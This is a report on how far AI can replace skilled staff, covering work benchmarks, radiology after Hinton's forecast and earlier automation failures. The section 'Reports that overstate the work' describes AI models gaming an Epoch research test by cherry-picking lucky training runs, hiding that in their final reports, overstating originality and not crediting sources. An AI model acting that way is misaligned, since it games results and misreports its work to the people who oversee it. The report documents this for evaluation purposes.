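That result is good evidence against replacing a researcher at Epoch with one of these models, but it depends partly on how Epoch chose the tasks. Before the October test, Epoch's researchers removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that work. If the organisation keeps removing tasks once AI can do them well, AI will always fall short on the rest, however much of the staff's work it has taken over. Eleven tasks at one small organisation are also weak evidence about other employers.

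### Reports that overstate the work

An AI's own account of its work is even less reliable than an automated judge, at least in research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch test in which Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a better way of training a language model. The researchers compared the results with a recently published human method that neither model had seen.

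Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, but it also made training much slower. The figure fell to 15 per cent after the researchers adjusted for the slowdown and excluded the part of the score due to repeated runs.

Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and used the ones that happened to score well. If ten runs differ only by luck, the best will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the typical one, so a useless method can appear to work. Fable 5 wrote while working that its repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Its final report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's did not mention them at all. Both reports also overstated how original the methods were.

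The human method was probably in the newer models' training data, which should have made the task much easier, but these models did not match its results either. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the method from its training data, but its output did not credit the source.

A manager who read only the final reports could easily conclude that AI had done the research. To find the inflated results, people who knew how such experiments go wrong had to check every claim. An employer that dismissed those people to save money would be unable to tell whether the replacement worked.

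### Why the scores differ so much

Brand and Burnham compare the Remote Labor Index with two other tests. OpenAI's GDPval consists of 1,320 tasks, such as preparing a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment, which experts devised for 44 occupations. APEX-Agents covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. It comes from Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train and test AI, whose *APEX Benchmarks* gives more recent results. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a software test that uses private code licensed from companies. Agents' Last Exam covers professional tasks at three levels of difficulty, and The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%* reports results from June. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested AI on unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics.

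| Test | Work | Scoring | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheoPhysEval | 50 physics calculations, each up to about a day for an expert | Final answer right or wrong | 98% (October 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and legal tasks of about 2 hours | AI checks a list of facts | 75.5% (September 2026) |
| GDPval | Office tasks of about 7 hours | Experts compare with a professional's work | 74% (February 2026) |
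| Epoch's own work | 11 staff tasks | Share of criteria met | 65% (October 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects averaging 29 hours | Judges compare with a professional's work | 41.3% (November 2026) |
| Real-SWE | 10 changes to companies' private software | Share of attempts that solve the problem | 38.8% (September 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional tasks | Pass or fail | 24.0% (June 2026) |

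Newer models explain only some of the differences between the tests' results, because one model's scores also varied from test to test. GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 physics calculations right, met 65 per cent of Epoch's criteria and completed 20.8 per cent of the Remote Labor Index.

Scores that give partial credit can hide how often AI fails a complete assignment. Suppose an assignment has ten criteria and the client rejects it if the AI misses any of them. If the AI meets each criterion 65 per cent of the time, and failures are independent, it meets all ten only 1.3 per cent of the time (0.65¹⁰). At 90 per cent per criterion, the client accepts 35 per cent of assignments, and at 99 per cent, the client accepts 90 per cent. Most of the increase in accepted assignments therefore comes after the score passes 90 per cent. The O-ring model, in which one failed task can spoil a whole job, uses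 the same multiplication.

In practice failures are not independent, because AI does some assignments completely and others badly. On Agents' Last Exam, the leading system passed 24.0 per cent of tasks and had an average score of 42.8 per cent. If the tasks it passed earned full marks, the ones it failed averaged about 25 per cent. Another system passed 23.0 per cent of tasks but averaged 45.8 per cent. An employer that wanted finished work would prefer the first system, but one whose staff would correct every draft might prefer the second.

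Tests also differ in whether the AI gets all the information it needs or has to find it. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index provide only the necessary files. APEX-Agents adds duplicates and documents from unrelated projects, which is more like a real office. Having to find information can lower scores a lot in software, where an agent has to learn a company's own rules before changing its code. Fable 5.1 solved 63.6 per cent of the tasks in Mercor's software test but 38.8 per cent of those in Real-SWE. But Real-SWE has only ten tasks, and they may simply be harder.

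Familiar questions can inflate a score too. GPT-6 Sol scored 89.4 per cent on a public test of finding obscure information online, but 63.2 per cent on an extended version with new questions that Mercor's experts wrote. The new questions may be harder, or the model's training may have prepared it for the public ones.

Assignments also differ in whether testers can check the answer or have to judge the work. A physics calculation has one correct result, and the task states exactly what to calculate. GPT-6 Astra solved research-level physics calculations for less than $3 each on average. Graders first marked several of its answers wrong, then found that the answers were right and the human solutions contained errors. An advertisement or a research plan has no single correct result, and part of the expert's job is to decide what would be good. A manager who knows that AI does research-level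 physics might reasonably expect it to manage a chart, but it did not manage the harder charts at Epoch.

The choice of occupations also matters. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval and Agents' Last Exam for choosing fields by their share of the economy or from an official list of occupations. They argue that many tasks are not valuable enough to justify paying for the best models. Their own test has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect advanced AI to matter most, such as chip design, law and biology. Such a test is useful for tracking the best models but a poor guide for an agency head whose staff work in other fields.

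The official record on GDPval in February was 74 per cent, and newer models have probably passed it. Later figures often come from a version by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which has AI compare the models' outputs. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that this model leads the second edition with 1861 points on the Elo scale, which is also used to rank chess players. An Elo score compares a model with other models, but does not by itself show how often it matches a professional.

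### What the tests leave out

In GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index, the AI receives one set of instructions and submits one result. Professionals usually have to find out what a client wants, discuss a draft and adapt when the client changes their mind. Brand and Burnham also point out that the tasks are separate from a company's policies, processes and strategy, and that the test makers removed confidential and personal details, which may have simplified the files. They conclude that even very high scores would mean that professionals delegate more of their work to AI and spend more time planning and checking, as programmers already do, rather than that AI replaces whole jobs.

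None of these tests measures liability either, including who would compensate a client or what a professional's signature on the work is worth. The automation rate also ignores how serious a failure is, counting a clumsy logo and a dangerous structural drawing as one failure each. A design agency may find a 41 per cent success rate useful if someone filters out the bad work, but in a hospital the average matters less than how serious the errors are and whether anyone notices them in time.

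Few tests cover continuity, the ability to keep track of duties over days or months. One exception is ORGWorld, which simulates nine-hour workdays in which responsibilities change and the AI has to follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 per cent of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4 per cent, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20 per cent. The best result is impressive, but an employee who failed three days in ten would soon lose the job. If each day's result were independent of the others, Fable 5.2 would complete all five days of a working week about 16 per cent of the time.

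### Where the tests understate AI

A low score can reflect a poor test. The first agents on the Remote Labor Index had one hour for projects that took people 29 hours on average, and their computers had little of the relevant software. By July the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours, provided more than 30 professional applications and added the AI critic. Part of the rise from 4.2 to 15.8 per cent may therefore be due to better working conditions rather than better models. The first score of 2.5 per cent probably understated what AI could do in October 2025.

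The test setups still handicapped the models in some ways. Brand and Burnham note that Photoshop and the engineering program Fusion 360 do not run on the Linux computers the testers used, so agents had to rely on less capable substitutes. APEX-Agents originally made models manage 79 separate tools, many of which only wrapped ordinary software that the models could have used directly. An employer with a good technical team could get better results from the same models.

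The automation rate also excludes work that is nearly good enough. Suppose AI produces a design that would take a professional 20 hours, and the professional needs four hours to find and correct its faults. The employer saves 16 hours, but the project counts as a failure. If this happened on most projects, the employer could need far fewer designers while the automation rate stayed close to zero. When the faults are hard to find or the work needs a fresh start, using AI can take more time than it saves. To estimate staffing, a manager needs to know how long it takes to bring AI's work up to standard, which the Remote Labor Index does not measure.

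### How quickly a correct judgement expires

On the Remote Labor Index, a test of freelance projects, the best AI model completed about one project in 25 in February 2026 and two in five by November. A manager's estimate based on the February score would have been far too low by November. Brand and Burnham, writing in February, reasonably expected this test to be the slowest of their three for AI to master. On APEX-Agents, the top score rose from 30 per cent in February to 75.5 per cent in September, though Mercor revised the test in between.

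From launch to November 2026, the best rate on the Remote Labor Index doubled about every three months. At that pace, a six-month-old result understates current ability about fourfold. A hospital or agency that studies a system for half a year could easily reject it for faults that its successor no longer has. Projecting the trend forward is also risky, as Hinchcliffe warns, because a rate of 41.3 per cent can double only once before reaching the limit of 100.

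Judgements about whole jobs have stayed accurate for longer than judgements about parts of them. Ho's agents failed every task in February, and the much stronger models of October and November still did not meet Epoch's standard for employees. But over the same months, Epoch began using a model to make one kind of chart that its staff used to make. A manager who said in February that AI could not replace a researcher at Epoch would still have been right in November, but might have been wrong about which parts of the job still needed a person.

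## Radiology since the 2016 forecast

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that within five years deep learning, the method behind today's AI, would do better than radiologists. He added, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already", as a trainee radiologist recalled in The New Republic in 2024. As of December 2026, both the five-year and ten-year deadlines have passed.

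### The forecast and the advice

Gans, who was there, separates Hinton's forecast that AI would take over the reading of images from his advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton was an expert on what AI could learn to see, but his advice also depended on the rest of a radiologist's job, the number of scans doctors would order, and the rules hospitals must follow. Gans recalls that nobody on stage objected and that he too found the argument compelling. When he and his co-authors later studied the job for their book *Prediction Machines*, they concluded that people would keep five roles in the short and medium term, including choosing which image to take and overruling the machine.

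Hinton has revised his forecast several times. In 2023 he said AI would need another 10 or 15 years to match radiologists, which moved the date to between 2033 and 2038. *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025) reports an email in which Hinton said he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He wrote that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

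By June 2026 Hinton was calling his forecast "a bad prediction". In Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he explains that he had not expected cheaper reading to lead to more scans, and that he knew too little about the work. He had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student with a medical degree who did not much like people and had found a job that consisted only of interpreting scans. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans "in the end", a prediction with no deadline to check it against. He does not know whether there will be more or fewer radiologists.

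### Jobs, pay and workload since 2010

The number of American radiologists has grown, though not by much more than the population. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* describes a Yale study that counted 34,328 practising radiologists in 2010 and 38,306 in 2022. The study's figures imply that the population grew by almost 8 per cent over the same years, which accounts for about two-thirds of the increase. The American College of Radiology counts a rise of 17.3 per cent between 2014 and 2023. It also finds that the share of radiologists leaving the profession each year is growing.

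| Measure (United States) | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Practising radiologists | 34,328 (2010) | 38,306 (2022) |
| Radiologists per 100,000 people | 11.1 (2010) | 11.5 (2022) |
| New training positions per year | 1,090 (2010) | 1,449 (2025) |
| Share of radiologists leaving each year | 1.1% (2014) | 2.5% (2022) |
| Average pay | about $350,000 (2015) | $520,000 (2025) |

Both headcounts stop by 2023, so they can't show the effect of newer AI, but the evidence on pay and vacancies is more recent. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a Medscape study that put average pay at $571,000 in 2025, up 9 per cent in a year. The lower figure in the table comes from the writer Deena Mousa, whom Gans quotes. By her figures, pay rose 48 per cent in ten years, but consumer prices rose by about a third, so the real increase was closer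 to a tenth. In May 2026 a recruiting platform counted 7,469 open radiology jobs, 1,470 of them open for more than 60 days.

The Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital group, has increased its number of radiologists by 55 per cent since the forecast, to more than 400. Journalists often cite this increase, but it is far above the national rate, and a famous hospital can recruit radiologists from less famous ones.

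Even a shortage of radiologists does not guarantee hiring. In Britain, where patients were waiting for diagnoses, 36 per cent of public radiology departments had frozen radiologist hiring in 2025, up from 19 per cent in 2024, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *RCR releases latest data on workforce*. A fall in the number of radiologists would therefore not prove that AI had replaced them, and AI may save labour even while the number grows.

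Official projections show continued demand. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment in radiology to grow by 5 per cent between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3 per cent for all occupations. A federal health agency expects the supply of radiologists to cover 90 per cent of demand in 2038.

In *Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055*, Christensen, Parikh and colleagues project 26 to 40 per cent more radiologists in 2055 than in 2023. The ACR's research institute now puts the increase at 20.9 per cent if radiologists keep leaving at their post-pandemic rate. A companion study, *Projected US Imaging Utilization, 2025 to 2055* (2025), projects 17 to 27 per cent more imaging. The supply figures are based on training places and departures, and the imaging figures on how many scans people have now. If AI let each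 radiologist read twice as many scans, the projected shortage would become a large surplus.

### What hospitals can buy

By March 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, had authorised 1,524 devices that use AI. RT Medical's *FDA reveals the top 10 radiology AI vendors* reports that 1,164 of them were for radiology. Nearly all AI devices reach the market through a streamlined process called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

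FDA clearance is weak evidence that a product helps patients. A team led by MIT researchers looked for registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time, of 1,059 cleared radiology devices and found trials for three, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. The other devices may work well, but a hospital administrator could not learn that from a public trial.

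Roughly half of American radiologists use AI in some capacity, according to AuntMinnie's opinion article *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*. That use can be minimal. The trainee who wrote in The New Republic had one rudimentary AI package on his workstation in 2024. By contrast, the Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models across all its departments and has a 40-person AI team in radiology. One Mayo tool measures kidney volume, saving a radiologist 15 to 30 minutes per examination. Theodora Potretzke, who helped design it, trusts the measurement but still interprets the image herself.

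### Why demand for radiologists held up

The most common explanation is that radiologists do much more than read images. Mousa puts diagnosis at about a third of their time. The rest goes to tasks such as supervising examinations, advising other doctors and teaching. If that is right, a department whose AI did all the reading would still need about two-thirds of its staff for the same caseload. Economists would call the job a "strong bundle" if the other tasks are hard to separate from the reading.

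But a one-third cut would still be very large, so this can't be the whole explanation. The share also varies widely. Jeff Chang, a co-founder of Rad AI, used to read 150 to 200 studies in a night shift. In a ten-hour shift, that is one every three or four minutes, which leaves little time for anything else. Hinton's former student and the radiologists at iKang, the Chinese health-check company, had similar jobs. Hinton's forecast was wrong for the average radiologist but closer to the truth for radiologists with jobs like these.

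Employment of radiologists can remain stable even when AI saves a lot of their time, if caseloads grow. American radiologists' caseloads rose by 25 per cent between 2018 and early 2025, according to figures that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites. Suppose that AI had halved reading time in those years and that reading takes a third of a radiologist's hours. Each case would then need a sixth less work, but the larger caseload would still require 4 per cent more staff (0.833 × 1.25 = 1.04).

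An ageing population explains little of the extra work. In the projection to 2055, ageing accounts for only 12 to 27 per cent of the growth in imaging and would add at most about 7 per cent to the number of scans over three decades. Population growth accounts for the rest, because the projection holds each person's use of imaging constant. Neither ageing nor population growth comes close to explaining a 25 per cent rise in about seven years, when the population grew by only 4 or 5 per cent, so doctors must have been ordering more scans per patient.

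Hinton thinks they did so because reading got cheaper. That may happen in time, but the evidence so far is thin. A doctor who orders a scan rarely pays for it, and an insured patient sees only part of the price. AI may have had more effect on how hospitals take scans than on how they read them. René Vidal, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that AI can produce a good MRI image from fewer measurements, so a hospital can scan more patients in a day. This kind of AI complements radiologists because it gives them more images to read. To test Hinton's explanation, researchers could compare whether scans that AI has made cheaper to read have grown faster than other scans.

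Narrow products were a good explanation until recently. Charles Kahn, a radiologist who edits a journal on AI in his field, told Lohr in 2025 that most of the tools "look for one thing". A tool might find lung nodules on a chest scan but ignore a broken rib. A radiologist would need dozens of them to cover an ordinary day's work, and their combined false alarms could slow the radiologist down even if each tool were accurate. If 20 independent tools each raise a false alarm on 2 per cent of healthy scans, about a third of healthy scans will set off at least one (1 − 0.98²⁰ = 0.33).

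Newer products do more of a radiologist's job than a nodule detector does. In June 2026 the FDA gave its breakthrough designation to a tool from Aidoc that analyses chest X-rays and writes the report (AuntMinnie, 2026). The designation speeds up review but does not mean that the tool works.

Some systems also perform worse outside the hospitals where their makers tested them. The FDA cited variable performance in April 2026 when it refused to exempt some radiology software from review before sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. Of the radiology AI trials the MIT-led team did find, a third excluded pregnant women and almost all excluded children. Missing evidence doesn't show that a product would fail, but it gives a hospital good reason to be cautious. Unlike the Mayo Clinic, a small hospital can't afford a 40-person AI team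 to build and test its own tools.

Payment and liability rules are a more definite obstacle. Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read. Mousa adds that liability insurers are reluctant to cover automated diagnosis, because one faulty model could harm many more patients than a careless doctor would. These rules explain why hospitals don't let AI read scans alone, but not why they want more radiologists, since a physician who reads twice as fast still satisfies the rules. iKang cut its radiologists by 60 per cent while still having a person read every scan.

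These explanations together suggest that AI has so far saved less reading time than Hinton expected, and on a smaller part of the job, while the number of scans grew. The sources don't show how much each factor contributed.

### What trials have found

Giving radiologists an accurate AI does not necessarily improve their diagnoses. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the economist Nikhil Agarwal and three colleagues gave professional radiologists chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's history. The history improved their diagnoses, but on average the predictions did not. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own opinion. They also treated it as an independent second opinion, although its predictions were often based on the same features of the image. If the radiologist and the AI both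 flag a faint shadow, the AI's warning adds little to what the radiologist already knew.

Agarwal and his colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists could learn to avoid these mistakes, each case should usually go to either a person or the AI. The AI they tested is now old, but how to divide the cases is still an open question.

The Swedish MASAI trial tested one way of dividing the work between AI and radiologists in routine breast screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. In the trial, AI scored each scan for risk, sent it to one or two radiologists, and marked suspicious areas. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to this system and 52,872 to the usual two readers.

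AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* gives the earlier results. Radiologists had 44 per cent less screen reading to do and found 29 per cent more cancers, without more false positives. The final results concern interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the following:

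| Outcome | AI and one or two radiologists | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20 per cent compared with standard screening. The measured rate was 12 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher, so the system stayed within the limit. An announcement on ecancer said that AI-supported mammography "reduces" later diagnoses by 12 per cent, but the trial did not establish any reduction, and an administrator who read only the announcement would think the evidence stronger than it is.

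The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, a difference of 76. Yet the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). Some of the other 65 extra cancers might have been found at the next screening anyway, and some might never have harmed the patient. Finding a cancer early can still help a patient greatly, but the 29 per cent increase in cancers found overstates the benefit if many of the extra cancers were harmless.

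MASAI is good evidence that AI can replace part of radiologists' work. How much reading a hospital would save depends on how many radiologists now read each mammogram. With two readers, 100 mammograms need 200 readings, and a 44 per cent cut leaves 112. In the United States one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so 100 mammograms already need only 100 readings. An American hospital could copy the Swedish system to find more cancers, but not to reduce the number of readings. The researchers did not propose cutting staff. In the trial's press announcement, which AJMC quotes, the lead author Jessie Gommers said that radiologists could focus on other clinical tasks, which might shorten waiting times.

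Every scan in MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI-supported mammography, was seen by at least one radiologist. In early 2026, AuntMinnie described it as the only randomised trial of its kind with results. No comparable trial appears to have tested AI that clears patients on its own, and MASAI's results can't be assumed to apply to such a system. Po-Hao Chen, a radiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, says that much of an algorithm's performance comes from the expert who reviews its output.

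### Hospital chiefs and radiologists in 2026

Mitchell Katz, the head of New York's public hospitals, wants to go further than MASAI. At the March 2026 panel where he said AI could replace many radiologists, he asked the other hospital chiefs whether there was any reason not to push New York to let AI read images "without a radiologist". Sandra Scott, who runs a small Brooklyn hospital with little money to spare, said this "would be a game-changer", Radiology Business reported.

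If the AI marked one mammogram in ten as abnormal and radiologists checked only those, Katz's plan would need 10 readings per 100 women, compared with 112 in MASAI. This would bring savings but add risk, because radiologists would see the AI's false alarms but not the cancers it missed, which would be among the 90 scans they didn't read.

David Lubarsky said that a negative result at his hospitals is wrong about 3 times in 10,000. In the Swedish MASAI trial, about 16 in 10,000 women in the AI group and 18 in the other had an interval cancer. The gap is more likely to come from differences in how the figures were measured than from Lubarsky's system being five times better than a Swedish radiologist with AI. He was speaking only of women not at high risk. His hospitals may also have followed them for less than two years, or counted only cancers that a radiologist saw and the AI missed. A hospital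 chief should find out which of these explanations applies before relying on his figure.

Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's public hospitals, replied to Katz in April with a financial argument. According to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*, he said that radiologists' labour makes up less than 1 per cent of the county health department's $9.2 billion budget. Even a free AI that replaced all of them would save under $92 million a year. The department expects a yearly shortfall of $1.2 billion within four years, so the saving would cover less than 8 per cent of it. Brunner rightly concluded that replacement would not rescue the finances, although most hospital chiefs would still want to save $92 million. His department also has largely fixed revenue, so it gains nothing from reading more scans. A hospital that earns a fee for each scan could profit from faster reading without dismissing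 anyone.

Other doctors objected less to AI than to the idea of being replaced. Hu (2026), a Canadian radiology resident who has worked as an AI engineer for ten years, expects physicians to keep a pivotal role for the next 10 to 20 years. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, said in November that AI will not replace doctors but that they will have to use it (Southwick, 2026).

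Chen worries about a less visible change, in which hospitals use AI to replace a specialist radiologist with a primary care doctor, or a doctor with a nurse. He thinks this might work for some conditions but not for most that radiologists look for, such as cancer and deadly infections. A hospital could make these replacements without letting AI read images on its own.

Automation could also weaken training, because future radiologists will have fewer scans to learn from if AI takes the easy ones. The trainee in The New Republic argues that such scans become easy only after a radiologist has read thousands. He also cites evidence that inexperienced radiologists are more likely to accept a wrong AI reading. Curtis Langlotz of Stanford University told Smithsonian Magazine that a radiologist working with AI has to find rare mistakes among many correct answers, including mistakes that no human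 would make. Hospitals that automate the easy scans may therefore need more skilled radiologists to check the rest, but find it harder to train them.

### Whether Hinton was wrong or early

Hinton's forecast about reading images was premature, and he was wrong to say that we should stop training radiologists. He predicted roughly that AI on its own would do better than radiologists across the whole field by 2021, or by 2026 at the latest. In mammography, AI with one or two radiologists now finds more cancers than two radiologists do without it. That is well short of his forecast, but it is progress in the direction he expected, as are tools that draft whole reports.

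The advice would have been harmful even if AI had progressed somewhat faster. Radiologists train for at least five years after medical school, so if American hospitals had taken no new trainees from 2017, the first missing group would have been due to start work in 2022. With about 1,200 fewer radiologists starting each year, the country would have had about 6,000 fewer by the end of 2026, or about 16 per cent of the workforce. In 2023, 69 per cent of radiologists already considered their organisation understaffed, according to Radiology Business's *'Understaffing is ubiquitous' in radiology*.

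Hinton's mistakes were only partly about AI. By his own account, he misjudged what radiologists do and how many scans doctors would order, and he had no special knowledge of either. A hospital chief can more easily find out both. Katz's claim is also narrower than Hinton's, at least for breast screening, and a hospital could test it by having AI read scans first while radiologists continue to read all of them.

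Gans compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine. If the canary dies, something other than the air may have killed it, but if it lives, the air is safe. Since radiologists seemed especially exposed to AI and are thriving, he argues, workers in other fields can be more confident. But their success shows only that they were safe under the conditions at the time. Most of the record comes from years when hospitals had narrow AI tools, and payment rules gave radiologists protection that few other professionals have. A student who starts medical school in 2026 and chooses radiology will finish training in about 2036 and will need the work to last into the 2060s.

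## Attempts to replace skilled staff before generative AI

American hospitals never acted on Hinton's advice, so radiology shows little about what happens after an employer takes skilled work away from people. Other organisations did so long before chatbots existed, and several of these attempts ended in court cases or public inquiries that documented them in detail. The software was far weaker than the AI of 2026, but in some cases much better software would have failed too.

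### Expert systems in the 1980s

Companies first tried to automate expert judgement on a large scale with expert systems, programs that apply hundreds or thousands of if-then rules. Engineers wrote the rules after interviewing specialists, which was slow and expensive because specialists often can't say what rules they follow. The programs worked well on cases their rules covered but could give absurd answers on cases just outside them. By the early 1990s many companies had abandoned their systems.

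The best-known success was XCON, at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC sold computers in an enormous number of combinations, and skilled technicians checked each order for missing or incompatible parts. XCON began taking over this work in 1980. By 1986 it had processed about 80,000 orders with an accuracy of 95 to 98 per cent, and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year. DEC's engineers knew every part the company sold, and people found mistakes as soon as they tried to assemble the computer. Even so, DEC had to change about half of XCON's rules every year to keep up with its products.

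### Indiana's welfare offices

In 2006 Indiana's governor, Mitch Daniels, announced that online forms and call centres would replace most face-to-face welfare casework. Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, report that officials expected faster processing, lower costs and less fraud. The officials thought caseworkers' personal relationships with recipients invited fraud. One caseworker had helped members of a church steal $62,000, but the state's error rates for food assistance were only slightly above the national average, and below those of neighbouring Ohio and Michigan.

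In December 2006 Indiana signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM. About 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to private call centres, so most of the staff stayed on but in a different job. Previously, each caseworker had guided a list of families through the whole application. Under the new system, staff picked up single tasks from a computerised queue, and a family spoke to a different person at every call. Matt Pierce, a state legislator, told Eubanks (2013) that the governor's theory was "that caseworkers are not important".

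The call centres were soon overwhelmed, and tens of thousands of calls went unanswered. Applicants made more mistakes without a caseworker's help, and staff often treated a mistake as a refusal to cooperate. The letters refusing benefits did not identify the mistake. About 11,000 documents were waiting for processing in December 2007, and nearly 283,000 documents had gone missing by early 2009. One woman lost her health insurance because she missed a telephone interview while she was in hospital with terminal cancer.

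IBM's system reached only 59 of Indiana's 92 counties before the state stopped the expansion, which let Wu and Meyer compare counties with and without it. They used records of nearly 3 million recipients and left out the two most populous counties, which were too unlike the rest. Enrolment in both groups had followed parallel trends before the change. One year after the change, enrolment in the automated counties was 15 per cent lower for food assistance, 24 per cent lower for cash aid to families and 4 per cent lower for Medicaid health insurance.

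Fraud detection is unlikely to be the main reason enrolment fell, because Wu and Meyer found that the people who lost benefits at renewal were poorer, less educated and more often disabled than those who kept them. At the first application, the system instead discouraged people who needed the help less.

The differences between programmes came largely from how often people had to prove they still qualified. Families on cash aid renewed every six months and most Medicaid recipients once a year. If each renewal carries a 10 per cent risk of wrongly losing benefits, the risk over a year is 10 per cent for someone who renews once and 19 per cent (1 − 0.9²) for someone who renews twice. An error rate that looks tolerable for one transaction can therefore do much more harm over a year.

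Indiana cancelled the contract in 2009 after less than three years, having paid IBM $437 million, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *State, IBM contest $62 million award for canceled welfare contract*. The state and IBM then sued each other. In 2012 the trial judge, David Dreyer, rejected the state's claim and blamed both "misguided government policy and overzealous corporate ambition", according to Indianapolis Business Journal's *Indiana can't collect on IBM welfare lawsuit, judge rules*.

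The state's Supreme Court reversed Dreyer's main finding. He had partly excused IBM because a recession and natural disasters had brought a surge of applications, but the court reasoned that the contract already gave IBM ways to deal with such events (Indiana Office of Court Services, *State v. International Business Machines Corp*, 2016). In 2019 the court upheld damages of $128 million. After deducting what the state owed for equipment and other fees, IBM had to pay $78.2 million (David, *International Business Machines Corporation v. State of Indiana*, 2019).

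Of those damages, $125 million covered the extra cost of Indiana's next system, which had more local offices, more staff and more in-person meetings. One judge dissented because IBM had never agreed to provide that more expensive system. The contract capped the claim at $125 million, so the figure is a rough minimum for what it cost to bring people back.

Indiana kept parts of IBM's technology and put caseworkers back in local offices. Dreyer concluded that the state had "a new welfare system that works better". In The Indiana Lawyer's *Ruling for IBM likely first act in legal epic*, Daniels says the backlog of cases fell 81 per cent after IBM left, though he was defending his own policy. Welfare advocates received far fewer complaints but still found the system hard to use.

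### Watson and cancer treatment

IBM's Watson, a question-answering system, won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The next year MD Anderson, a leading cancer hospital in Houston, began working with IBM on a version called the Oncology Expert Advisor. It would read the records of leukaemia and lung cancer patients so that doctors could "offer care advice and match patients with clinical trials", in the words of an audit quoted in ITPro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017). The system was meant to let other doctors get specialist advice without asking a specialist, though nobody proposed dismissing oncologists.

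MD Anderson spent $62.1 million on the Advisor and never put it into use. Almost $40 million went to IBM and more than $21 million to the consultancy PwC, nearly all without the board's approval, according to CIO. The hospital changed its patient-record software during the project, and nobody updated the Advisor to work with the new software, so it could not read current patients' records (Open Minds' *University Of Texas Ends Cancer Collaboration Project With IBM*). The hospital put the project on hold in late 2016.

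The audit of MD Anderson's Watson project found that the hospital had skirted procurement rules (The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin's abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn't follow standard procedures* (2017)), but it did not examine whether the system gave good advice. Watson also lacked access to patient records, and without them a system with perfect judgement would have been just as useless. The project's failure therefore does not prove that Watson could not do an oncologist's work, although people often cite it as proof.

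The evidence is better for Watson for Oncology, a separate product that IBM sold to hospitals in several countries. By the end of 2015 it had taken in nearly 15 million pages of medical text. But *The impact of artificial intelligence in medicine on the future role* explains that its recommendations came from doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer hospital, who specified how to treat particular kinds of patient. A hospital in India that was short of oncologists was therefore buying advice based on how a rich American hospital treated its patients.

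Researchers usually tested Watson by comparing its advice with that of a hospital's own team of specialists. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* found 26 such studies, and agreement ranged from 23.2 to 95.83 per cent. Agreement tended to be lower for older patients, advanced cancers and hospitals that could not easily get the recommended treatments. In one Thai study of 590 cases, agreement was about 80 per cent overall but 56 per cent for past cases of cervical cancer, and doctors in China mostly disagreed with Watson because of cost (*Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*).

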